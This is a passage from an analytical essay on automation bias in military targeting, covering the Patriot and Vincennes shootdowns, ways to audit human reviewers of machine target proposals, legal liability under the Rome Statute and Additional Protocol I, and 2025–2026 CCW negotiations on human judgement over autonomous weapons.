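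The crew that shot down the Tornado checked the computer's classification and had little other information, so the evidence that they personally were biased is weak. The stronger criticism is of the Army, which had taught them to rely on a classification without telling them when it was likely to be wrong.

It was likely to be wrong in Iraq because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, in which most fast-approaching objects are missiles. Hawley puts the wrongful shootings at two out of eleven engagements, so errors on two of some 41,000 flights made nearly one engagement in five a mistake.

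Hawley traces the Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode to the mode's earlier success. The mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance was not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army was so pleased with the results that it relied on the mode more while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in his explanation of the shootings, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

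Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks for the causes earlier, in how armed forces buy software. Contractors often write it with little input from the soldiers who will use it, and those soldiers first try it when it is too late to change the basic design. In 1991, a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed that nobody would run the computer long enough without restarting it for the error to matter. The people who had to decide whether to rely on the system did not know when it would fail.

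### The USS Vincennes and the Navy's approach

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles much as Patriot does, had measured the airliner's flight correctly. The plane was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according to the Pentagon report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

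By then the crew believed that the aircraft was military. An operator had picked up a military IFF signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas and attached it to the airliner that was taking off, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Aegis soon detected the airliner's civilian signal as well, but the officer in charge of air defence accepted the military one because Iranian military aircraft used both. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone, and the sailor reported that there was no such flight.

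The crew of the Vincennes had correct data and made several checks, but each check strengthened a mistake they had already made. None of them trusted the computer too much. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that they were acting under severe stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. More human involvement would not obviously have helped, since people were already identifying the aircraft. The system may still have been partly at fault. Ding argues that the way the Navy developed the software also made the crew likely to fail, and they misread the display under fire even though the altitude it showed was correct.

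*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems can do almost the same things, from manual identification to firing without human input, so the comparison is a good test of how much an organisation's habits matter. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified track. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Its training materials also warned that parts of the system fail.

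The CSET comparison shows that two services can develop different habits in using similar machines. It can't show which habits are safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents, and the Army faced ballistic missiles that left less time for discussion. The Navy's scepticism could also endanger civilians. According to a 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, sailors who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew who distrust their equipment and follow that rule will shoot at an airliner whose transponder has failed. The law of armed conflict instead presumes civilian status in cases of doubt.

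The Navy's approach failed again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea and shot one down. In findings released a year later, the Navy blamed a lack of integrated training with the rest of the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not challenge the mistake hard enough, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Some people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them. The findings show that an override can fail even among qualified people, but they do not establish that anybody over-trusted the ship's computers.

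### Gaza, Ukraine and the fighting of 2026

The best-known recent allegations concern the Israeli army's Lavender and Gospel systems. In reports for +972 Magazine in 2023 and 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described Gospel as software that proposed buildings to strike and Lavender as software that marked people as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told him that they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said they did so knowing that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

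The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described its systems as tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The review time and the error rate are claims by anonymous officers, and the army disputes them.

Even on the officers' account, Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems, because a person had to act before each strike. Their use doesn't show how well an autonomous weapon would perform, but it is relevant to whether approval by a person protects anyone. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 people as targets in an hour. If 10% of them were wrongly marked, that would be 18 mistakes. Checking only whether each target was a man would miss every wrongly marked man, even if the officer spent a full minute on it. But an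 officer who had already read the intelligence file might learn something useful in 20 seconds, so the content of the review matters at least as much as its length.

Allegations about the wars of 2026 are easier to find than official conclusions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It also cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran. Such a link may mean only that planners used AI during the same campaign. Civilians also die from old intelligence, bad aim or a decision to accept the harm, so their deaths alone do not show that a machine chose the target or that an officer deferred to one.

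The same caution applies when soldiers hit their own side. US Central Command announced on 2 March 2026 that three American F-15s had been involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait and that the pilots were safe. The incident clearly resembles the Tornado case, but there it took an RAF inquiry to distinguish the role of the failed transponder from that of the crew's misplaced trust. A headline about the Kuwait incident doesn't provide enough information to make that distinction.

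### Remedies and the evidence for them

The quickest way for an armed force to reduce automation bias is to take the decision to fire away from the crew. After the second Patriot shooting, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that this practically removed Patriot from the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The Army was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

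Training crews on known failures is more promising. The Army now teaches Patriot crews that the system can be wrong, has them practise on incidents like those of 2003, and shows them how to query a classification. Explaining a system's errors beforehand only partly helped Skitka's students, and Hawley's evidence from the field is similarly mixed. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley blames training that is still too short and postings that move people on before they become proficient. Crews also need practice on difficult cases they haven't seen, because a crew that has memorised the Tornado incident may have learned only how to handle that incident.

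Someone also has to discover how a system fails before operators can be taught about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US military certify such systems before awarding a contract, to learn under what conditions each is most likely to fail. Ding would involve operators much earlier in the software's development. He cites the 2021 Kabul airlift, where the Air Force used software that its developers had improved in repeated rounds. One success in an evacuation is modest evidence about missile crews, but involving operators earlier might have prevented the overly broad rules that misclassified the Tornado, which a sceptical crew could not have rewritten in a minute.

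Showing people how uncertain the machine is should help them decide when to check it. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with pilots in a simulator who had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more willing to reverse a response that was not working. The information has to be accurate for the crew's location, since alarms from the invented radar detector were far less reliable in the busy area than in the quiet one.

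Warnings can also become so common that people stop reading them. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Its operators could press one key to proceed, and some did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator kept restarting it and gave a patient repeated overdoses. Officers using a console that marked every target "uncertain" would learn to dismiss the warning in the same way.

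Another remedy is to make the officer judge the target before she sees the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this type on decisions about food. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations from the AI did, although people liked them less. But answering first did not protect Holbrook's participants, perhaps because they had nothing left to check. An officer therefore needs the raw picture both when she makes her first judgement and when she reconsiders it. She also needs more time, which a ship under missile attack doesn't have. People can also cling to a first judgement, as happened on the Vincennes, so if the machine disagrees, the officer should check the target again rather than just weigh its answer against hers.

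Second reviewers have a poor record. Skitka's pairs of students missed about as much as students working alone, the two Patriot batteries and their command centre reinforced one another's error, and many people aboard the Gettysburg could have objected. A second reviewer who sees the first one's answer, or the same label from the same computer, mostly adds confidence. She would probably be more useful if she worked from a different source, gave her answer before hearing her colleague's and could stop the strike on her own, but none of these cases tested that arrangement.

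Planting errors trains reviewers and measures how many errors they catch. Airport security does this routinely, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The practice may help because it makes errors less rare, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. An armed force could mix false proposals into the lists of targets its officers review, provided that approving one could never lead to a strike. With a weapon that fires unless somebody vetoes the shot, it would have to do this in exercises. Officers might come to treat every odd-looking target as a test, or learn to recognise the planted ones by their style.

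A test also needs enough planted errors. If an officer catches 18 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Twenty errors are enough to identify someone who approves everything, but too few to distinguish a good reviewer from an excellent one.

### What an override rate can show

Commanders might prefer to audit how often reviewers reject the machine's proposals, because the software can easily record this. Suppose three reviewers in different units each receive 1,000 proposals and reject 20, an override rate of 2%.

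| | Accurate machine, attentive reviewer | Poor machine, reviewer who misses most errors | Poor machine, reviewer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Right proposals rejected | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 0 | 80 | 98 |

A low rate is what one would expect from an accurate machine, and also from an inattentive reviewer. A high rate is no better as proof, because a reviewer can reject a great many good proposals and still miss the bad ones. In general,

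*override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r*

where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches, and *r* is the share of right proposals she rejects. The audit supplies one number, and the commander needs three.

She can estimate *e* by having a separate team, with more time and better sources, re-examine a random sample of all proposals. The sample must include approved proposals, because that is where the missed errors are. The same team can estimate *r* by checking which rejected proposals were right. Planted errors give an estimate of *c*. It also helps to record what the reviewer opened before deciding, since a reviewer who never looked at the raw picture can't have checked the label against it.

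Once the team has these other numbers, it can interpret the override rate. If the team finds that 10% of proposals are wrong, and the reviewer catches 90% of planted errors, she should reject at least 9% of the proposals she sees. If she rejects only 2%, the planted errors are probably much easier to spot than the real ones.

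## Legal responsibility of a person who relied on the machine

The reviewer who caught only 20 of the 100 wrong proposals approved 80 strikes on the wrong targets. She broke the law of armed conflict if she relied on the machine without good reason. But a criminal court would ask what she believed when she approved the strikes, and a sincere belief may protect her even if it was foolish. This difference between the two legal tests explains much of the trouble lawyers have in holding anyone responsible for a machine's mistakes.

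### When it is reasonable to rely on a machine

Attackers may use instruments to meet their duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, so a commander can rely on a machine without breaching that duty, unless she could in practice have done more to find out whether the machine was right about the target.

Lawyers often apply the reasonable commander test here, as they do for proportionality. A commander meets the test if she did what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time, according to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The report adds that lawyers still dispute the standard.

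The test rules out hindsight. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of devastating northern Norway without military necessity. He had honestly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They never did, but the judges assessed his decision by how the situation looked to him at the time.

Information can be available to an operator even if she never looked at it. If she could have opened the raw image with one click and had a minute to spare, relying on the label "radar" is a poor excuse. If the console showed only the label, she had nothing to check it against, but she could usually have held fire, unlike the crew of a ship under missile attack.

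Bo and colleagues note that an officer may be able to rely more on automated information when the target is a military base than when it is a bridge or building that is a military objective only because of its location or use. The officer may therefore reasonably trust the label "military objective" on a radar but not on a hotel, even if the software recognises both objects equally well.

### What the commander must know about the machine

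The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require a weapon's user to have technical knowledge. Bo and colleagues found that some experts want users to understand how a complex weapon produces its results, while others think users need only know what effects it will have in the attack at hand. The second view is more workable, since gunners do not need to know the chemistry of a fuse. But an autonomous weapon's error rate depends on its surroundings, so the commander has to know how often it errs in conditions like hers and what it is known to mistake for a target. She also has to know where the legal reviewers said not to use it and whether anyone has changed the software since it was tested.

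A commander who uses an autonomous weapon does not have to repeat the tests herself. According to Bo and colleagues, users may assume that the people involved earlier acted in good faith, for example by testing the weapon properly. A warning or an earlier mistake can make that assumption unjustified. Some lawyers would call the commander negligent if she knew that an available update would make the weapon more accurate and did not install it. If she uses the weapon in circumstances that its reviewers did not approve, a prosecutor could cite this as evidence of what she knew or intended.

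Past errors are useful only if somebody collects them. Suppose the manual says that 1% of strikes hit the wrong object, and each of six units has had one such strike in its first 20 strikes. At the manual's rate, a unit has an 18% chance of at least one mistake in 20 strikes, so no commander has much reason to doubt the manual. But across all six units, six or more mistakes in 120 strikes would happen only about once in 700 times if the manual were right. Headquarters should see that the manual is probably wrong. If headquarters has the reports and does not warn the units, the commanders may still be acting reasonably while the armed force as a whole is not.

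### Why a mistaken belief is usually a defence

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for a crime. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates that intent or knowledge. A reviewer who believed that an airport radar was a military one did not intend to attack a civilian object.

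Article 32 of the Rome Statute does not require a mistake of fact to be reasonable. Judges are less likely to accept that someone sincerely held an absurd belief, but if they do accept it, the person lacked the intent the crime requires. Approving a strike can therefore breach the duty to verify a target without being a crime under the Statute. Failing to take precautions is not a war crime by itself either. Bo and colleagues say a court could at most treat the failure as evidence that a commander meant to target civilians.

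In 2015, an American gunship crew mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and destroyed it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. No autonomous weapon was involved, but a commander who trusted a machine that mislabelled a target could make the same defence.

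The person's legal responsibility depends largely on whether recklessness counts as intent. A reckless person foresees a risk of harm and takes it without justification. Many European legal systems have a similar concept, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts that it may happen. Additional Protocol I punishes certain attacks on civilians if the attacker acted "wilfully" and caused death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary and the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal read "wilfully" as covering recklessness, but not negligence.

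The Rome Statute is probably narrower. The Justice in Conflict blog post *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 as excluding both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, and says that the ICC confirmed this in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Earlier, the court's judges had accepted *dolus eventualis* in the Lubanga case in 2007, but other judges rejected it in the Bemba case in 2009. Some lawyers also argue that "intentionally" in the article on war crimes has a meaning separate from Article 30.

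*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), by Marta Bo of the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines the mental element for indiscriminate attacks carried out with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support. If the Rome Statute covers *dolus eventualis*, a user who accepted a high probability of an unlawful attack could be guilty. Otherwise, she could be guilty only if she meant to cause the harm or was practically certain of it.

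Over-trust makes conviction harder still, because a person who trusts the machine completely foresees no risk. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks whether trust in the computer could have excused the Patriot crew of 2003 if they had shot down an airliner instead of the Tornado. He considers the answer easy only for an operator who notices the machine's error and deliberately lets the attack continue. In other cases, the law perversely leaves an officer who looked at the picture, felt a doubt and fired anyway more exposed to prosecution than one who never looked. Some national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that rule does not cover someone who sincerely thought there was nothing to check.

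### Why command responsibility seldom helps

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to avoid the problem of intent, because it can make military commanders liable for crimes they did not know about. They are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate, and a munition cannot form an intent. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) concludes that if a war crime requires wilful action, autonomous weapons cannot currently commit one. Some lawyers compare the weapon to a soldier and argue that a commander who can monitor it, change its instructions and switch it off has effective control over it. Their argument stretches the article too far, because a commander's control over a weapon does not mean that a subordinate has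 committed a crime.

Article 28 can apply when a human subordinate commits a crime with the weapon. If an operator keeps sending munitions against a radar that she knows belongs to a civilian airport, her commander may be liable for failing to find out and stop her. If she makes an honest mistake, she has committed no crime under the Statute, so her commander cannot be liable under Article 28, even if he caused the mistake by giving her too much work.

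### One strike, three versions

Suppose one of the six munitions destroys the radar of a civilian airport and kills three technicians. The table shows who might be liable for each of three ways this could happen.

| | The user ignored a known fault | The user approved in seconds under an impossible workload | The user checked properly and the machine failed unforeseeably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user break the duty to take precautions? | Yes | Possibly | No |
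| Could the user be guilty of a war crime? | Perhaps under Additional Protocol I; under the Rome Statute only if she was practically certain of the strike, and perhaps not even then | Very unlikely, because of her mistake of fact | No |
| Who else may be liable? | A superior who knew and let the mission go ahead, or an engineer who hid the fault | The commander who set the workload, mainly under military discipline or national law | Nobody, unless an inquiry shows that someone should have foreseen the failure |
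| Is the state responsible? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The commander knows from a bulletin that the munition's receiver sometimes misidentifies this type of airport radar as the military one. She also knows that the airport is inside the boundary, but she launches without moving the boundary. This breaches the duty to take precautions, because she could easily have excluded the airport.

Whether she committed a crime depends partly on how often the receiver errs. Suppose the munitions will pass the airport ten times and each pass is independent. If the receiver confuses the radars on 2% of passes, the chance of at least one false match is 18%. If it confuses them on 60%, the chance is above 99.9%. At 18% she has taken a risk, which may be enough for liability under Additional Protocol I but probably not under the Rome Statute. At 99.9% a prosecutor could argue that she knew the strike would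 happen in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyers could still cite a 2008 decision in the Katanga case, which Bo reads as requiring direct intent for war crimes of this type. On that reading, knowing that civilians would be hit would not be enough if she did not mean to attack them.

National courts may be able to go further. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others could use their ordinary law on negligent killing. Lawful combatants are immune from prosecution for killing in war only when their acts comply with the law of armed conflict.

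An engineer who hid the fault would be hard to convict at the ICC. Bo and colleagues explain that the Rome Statute makes a person liable for helping with a war crime only if he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer protecting a contract has a different purpose. If he finished his work before the war began, prosecutors might also struggle to connect it to the armed conflict.

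In this case, the munitions need the operator's approval before they dive, so they are not autonomous weapons. All six detect a signal at once, and she has time to check only one properly. She approves all six, spending ten seconds on each, and one of the targets is the airport.

She believed all six were military radars, so Article 32 protects her. She may still have broken the duty to verify, because she could have withheld approval from the targets she had no time to check. How much blame she deserves depends on whether her training and orders allowed her to do that without being punished for lost targets.

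Her commander is more at fault. He could have foreseen before the mission that time would be short, and he planned an attack in which nobody could verify most of the targets. This breaks his own duty under Article 57, whatever she did. If operators had warned him that they were approving targets unseen and he sent them out anyway, a court applying Additional Protocol I might find him reckless. Otherwise he probably faces only military discipline or liability under a national negligence law.

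If autonomous munitions attack unless their operator vetoes them, a prosecutor would have to base the case on her failure to act. A 2023 article by Bo, summarised in the Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), examines whether failing to stop such an attack is a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because the states negotiating it could not agree on one. Removing the approval step may therefore make the operator harder to prosecute as well as making civilians less safe.

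**An unforeseeable failure.** The commander has recent test results from similar terrain. She has drawn the boundary well away from the airport, and an operator is watching each munition. A fault that no test had revealed corrupts one munition's position reading. The munition flies out of the area and dives on the airport before the operator can react. Nobody intended this, foresaw it or was careless, so nobody is criminally responsible.

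However, investigators should not accept too quickly that an accident was unforeseeable. An army that launches 20,000 munitions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of such a fault, should expect about two of these accidents, even if no commander can foresee that her own strike will cause one. Once the first strike has exposed the fault, the next commander can no longer use this excuse if she has been told about it, because she is in the same position as the commander who read the bulletin.

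### What a state owes without a guilty individual

States are responsible for violations of international law by their armed forces whether or not a court convicts anybody. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a claimant has to show that conduct attributable to the state broke an international obligation. A responsible state must stop the violation, make full reparation for the injury and, where circumstances require, offer guarantees that it will not repeat the violation.

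The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission applied this form of responsibility in a 2004 award. Eritrean aircraft had bombed a neighbourhood and a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele in 1998, killing dozens of civilians. The commission did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted them, and thought inexperienced personnel might have loaded the same wrong data into the computers of two aircraft. It still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, without having to decide which programmer or pilot was to blame.

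State responsibility suits cases where the operator's workload was impossible. The operator, her commander and the staff who bought too few consoles may each have contributed too little to be punished, but the state is responsible for their combined conduct. It also has its own duties to review new weapons, train its forces, provide legal advisers and investigate serious violations. A private software company's conduct is usually not attributable to the state unless the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. But a state party to Additional Protocol I breaches its own obligation if it fields the company's weapon without a proper review.

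States disagree about whether they are responsible when a weapon fails unforeseeably. Bo and colleagues quote the American view that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such" (international humanitarian law). Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction causes them. The general law of state responsibility does not require fault, but the specific rule a state is accused of breaking may require it. Additional Protocol I prohibits making civilians "the object of attack", which some lawyers read as covering only deliberate attacks. On that reading, the United States is right about accidental strikes on civilians, although a state that did not care what its weapon hit could still have made an indiscriminate attack.

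The Swiss position is fairer to the technicians' families, who cannot inspect the software and did not choose to bear its risks. It fits the existing wording less easily, which is a reason to change the law. Crootof proposes a separate regime of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong that leads to compensation instead of punishment. At present a state may offer the families a voluntary payment without accepting liability.

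State responsibility therefore closes much of the gap in theory, but less of it in practice. Usually another state has to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The state that carried out the attack also holds most of the evidence. Even if the claim succeeds, the money comes from that state's treasury, and the commander who ignored the bulletin may keep her post.

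### Whether the approver only absorbs the blame

Lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has the required guilty mind. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) applies the term both to harm caused by an algorithm and to harm caused by "a human relying on an algorithm". By this definition, having a person approve each strike does not eliminate the gap.

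Heller replies that war already has such a gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian lorry for a tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He thinks autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen the gap. His argument is convincing for unforeseeable failures, which differ little from a broken fin on a cruise missile. Bo answers that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, because armed forces too often use "mistake" for failures they built into their own procedures. Her answer is stronger when an operator has an impossible workload, because the error is then a predictable result of somebody's plan.

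The opposite danger is that investigators find someone to blame too easily. Bo points to aviation, where control moved to automated systems while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied aviation accidents, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but the company had chosen to rely on one person to monitor a car in which she seldom had to intervene.

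An army could use a nominal approver in the same way. She makes the attack look supervised, and if it goes wrong, the record shows that she approved it. But other people had duties before she approved the attack. Designers chose what the console would show, reviewers set conditions for its use, and the commander decided how many munitions she would watch. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, similarly notes that a person still chooses to use a fully autonomous weapon. That person may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, though blaming them may seem unfair if the weapon behaved unpredictably.

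The reply is right about the duties and refutes the claim that only the approver can be responsible, but it is weaker on enforcement. The operator's commander breaks Article 57 when he plans an attack that nobody can verify, but that breach is not in itself a war crime. Designers are further from the strike, and prosecutors would have to find out which of several teams made the decisive choice. Bo expects criminal law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise or who take foreseeable risks. This would make commanders easier to prosecute, but it could also make the overworked operator easier to convict unless courts consider what she could realistically have done. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or another AI-enabled targeting system.

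Armed forces do not need to wait for the courts to discipline officers for conduct that is not a war crime, or to decide what their systems record. If a log contains only the operator's approval, an investigator can trace the decision only to her. If it also names the officer who assigned her six munitions, the engineer who approved the last update and everyone who received the bulletin about airport radars, the investigator can trace the decision to the people who had time to think about it.

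## What states have agreed about human judgement and control

The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree that people remain accountable for what an autonomous weapon does. In September 2026 they also agreed that control and human judgement are needed to use one lawfully. They still disagree about whether the law requires a person to determine that an attack would be lawful, or only requires that the attack turn out to be lawful.

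### Four standards for the human role

"Human responsibility" is the least demanding of the four phrases that governments and campaigners use. The convention's members endorsed it in guiding principles in 2019, and the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 repeats that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. This makes a person accountable for a strike but does not specify what that person must have known or decided beforehand.

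The United States uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise this judgement. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although supervised guns that defend ships and bases against missiles are exempt. The directive does not define "appropriate", and American diplomats have told the expert group that no fixed level suits every situation. A commander's judgement hours before the strike can therefore be enough. Because the directive is a department policy, it binds nobody outside the department.

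The British organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Supporters of the term generally want the user to understand the weapon and its surroundings, limit where and how long it operates, and be able to intervene in time. Governments have never agreed on a definition. According to Reaching Critical Will, the United States told the expert group that states interpret "human control" and related terms differently.

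Until 2026, the expert group worked with the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows control to be looser over an empty sea than over a town. The United States objected that the term was new and that the law of armed conflict did not require it. It also opposed combining judgement and control in one standard, because this would leave more room for different interpretations.

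A hypothetical weapon shows where the four standards differ. It searches a valley for twelve hours and fires at anyone carrying a rifle, up to six times. It has no radio link, so nobody can monitor or stop it. The table compares it with the six radar munitions, which an operator is watching and can stop.

| Standard | Radar munitions with an operator | Unsupervised weapon aimed at people |
|---|---|---|
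| Human responsibility | Permits them, if people and the state answer for the strikes | Permits it on the same terms |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Permits them, if senior officials approve the weapon and the commander sets sensible limits | Does not rule it out, but senior officials would have to approve it |
| Meaningful human control | Probably permits them, if the operator has enough time and information | Forbids it |
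| Context-appropriate human judgement and control, as in the December 2025 draft | Permits them, if the user can anticipate and limit their effects | Forbids it if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects, and otherwise advises against it |

The law of armed conflict applies whichever phrase states choose. A shepherd with a rifle would match this weapon's target profile, so using it in most valleys would be unlawful. If the army had good evidence that only enemy soldiers were in the valley, an opponent relying on human responsibility or the American standard would have to show that this particular attack broke the law, perhaps because the weapon could not recognise a surrender. An opponent relying on meaningful human control could condemn the attack just because the weapon had no operator.

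Using the radar munitions becomes controversial if the enemy jams their link. The attack could still meet the principle of human responsibility and the American standard, since the commander made her judgement when she activated the munitions. It would also be acceptable under the December draft if the munitions destroy or deactivate themselves, because the draft treats such mechanisms as an alternative to a person switching the weapon off. It would not meet a strict version of meaningful human control, even though the targets are military radars.

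### The draft of December 2025

The December text was a working draft and states at the start that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". It prohibits the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. States "must" ensure individual accountability and must have ways to investigate incidents. Most of the measures that would put human judgement into practice are recommendations, worded with "should".

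The draft comes closest to requiring human legal judgement in a measure on the chain of command. States should ensure that autonomous weapons operate under a responsible chain of command, including by "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". The ICRC could read this as the determination it wants before each attack, but a legal adviser who writes a memorandum on which rules apply to the weapon has also assessed legal obligations, perhaps months before anyone proposes a strike. The clause also mentions the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, so the human must consider how the weapon behaves. It does not specify when the human must do this, or whether an earlier assessment is enough when the weapon is used in a new place.

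The draft is more concrete about scale. Under the draft, those responsible for the weapon should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, and states should help ensure this by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It sets no figures, so a commander who allows 24 hours over a whole province has limited both time and area. But she would still fall short of the recommendation if she could not anticipate what the weapon would do there. The limits therefore depend on what she can foresee, as in the ICRC's argument about activation.

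The draft's only line on automation bias is that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also recommends training and understandable displays, but it gives no way to tell whether any of this works. An army could put the word "Verify" on every prompt and claim to have followed the recommendation, even though the word made no difference to Skitka's students.

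An automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that Ukraine's delegate asked the group to replace "should" with "must" in the paragraphs on bias. He argued that reducing bias is one of the precautions in attack, and that precautions are a duty. This is right in some cases, such as when a commander knowingly gives an operator more targets than she can check. It is harder to derive a duty to adopt a particular training course or display when the evidence that it helps is weak. Peru suggested "to the extent feasible" for one of the bias paragraphs, a phrase closer to the wording of existing law.

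Another clause makes the difference between the verbs less clear. Under this clause, states "must" take all the draft's prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when they design, develop and use the weapons. A state must therefore consider the recommended limits but can decide not to adopt them.

### The dispute over who determines what

By the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair had proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegates discussed the change at length. Israel supported it because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates, according to another United Nations transcript. Pakistan preferred the old order because "control" without "human" might allow a machine to control itself. Norway called the reversal a major concession but was willing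 to consider it if the rest of the text made the human role clear.

Britain supported the change for a different reason. Its delegate said that human mechanisms are only part of the control an armed force needs, and that the critical element is human judgement in applying the law. On this view, the commander in the radar case judges where the munitions may strike but does not have to steer them, and the boundary in their software is one of the measures that put her judgement into effect.

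The next, more important sentence of the chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use of the weapon will comply with the law. This is close to the ICRC's central claim because it requires a person to make a determination and ties that determination to an attack.

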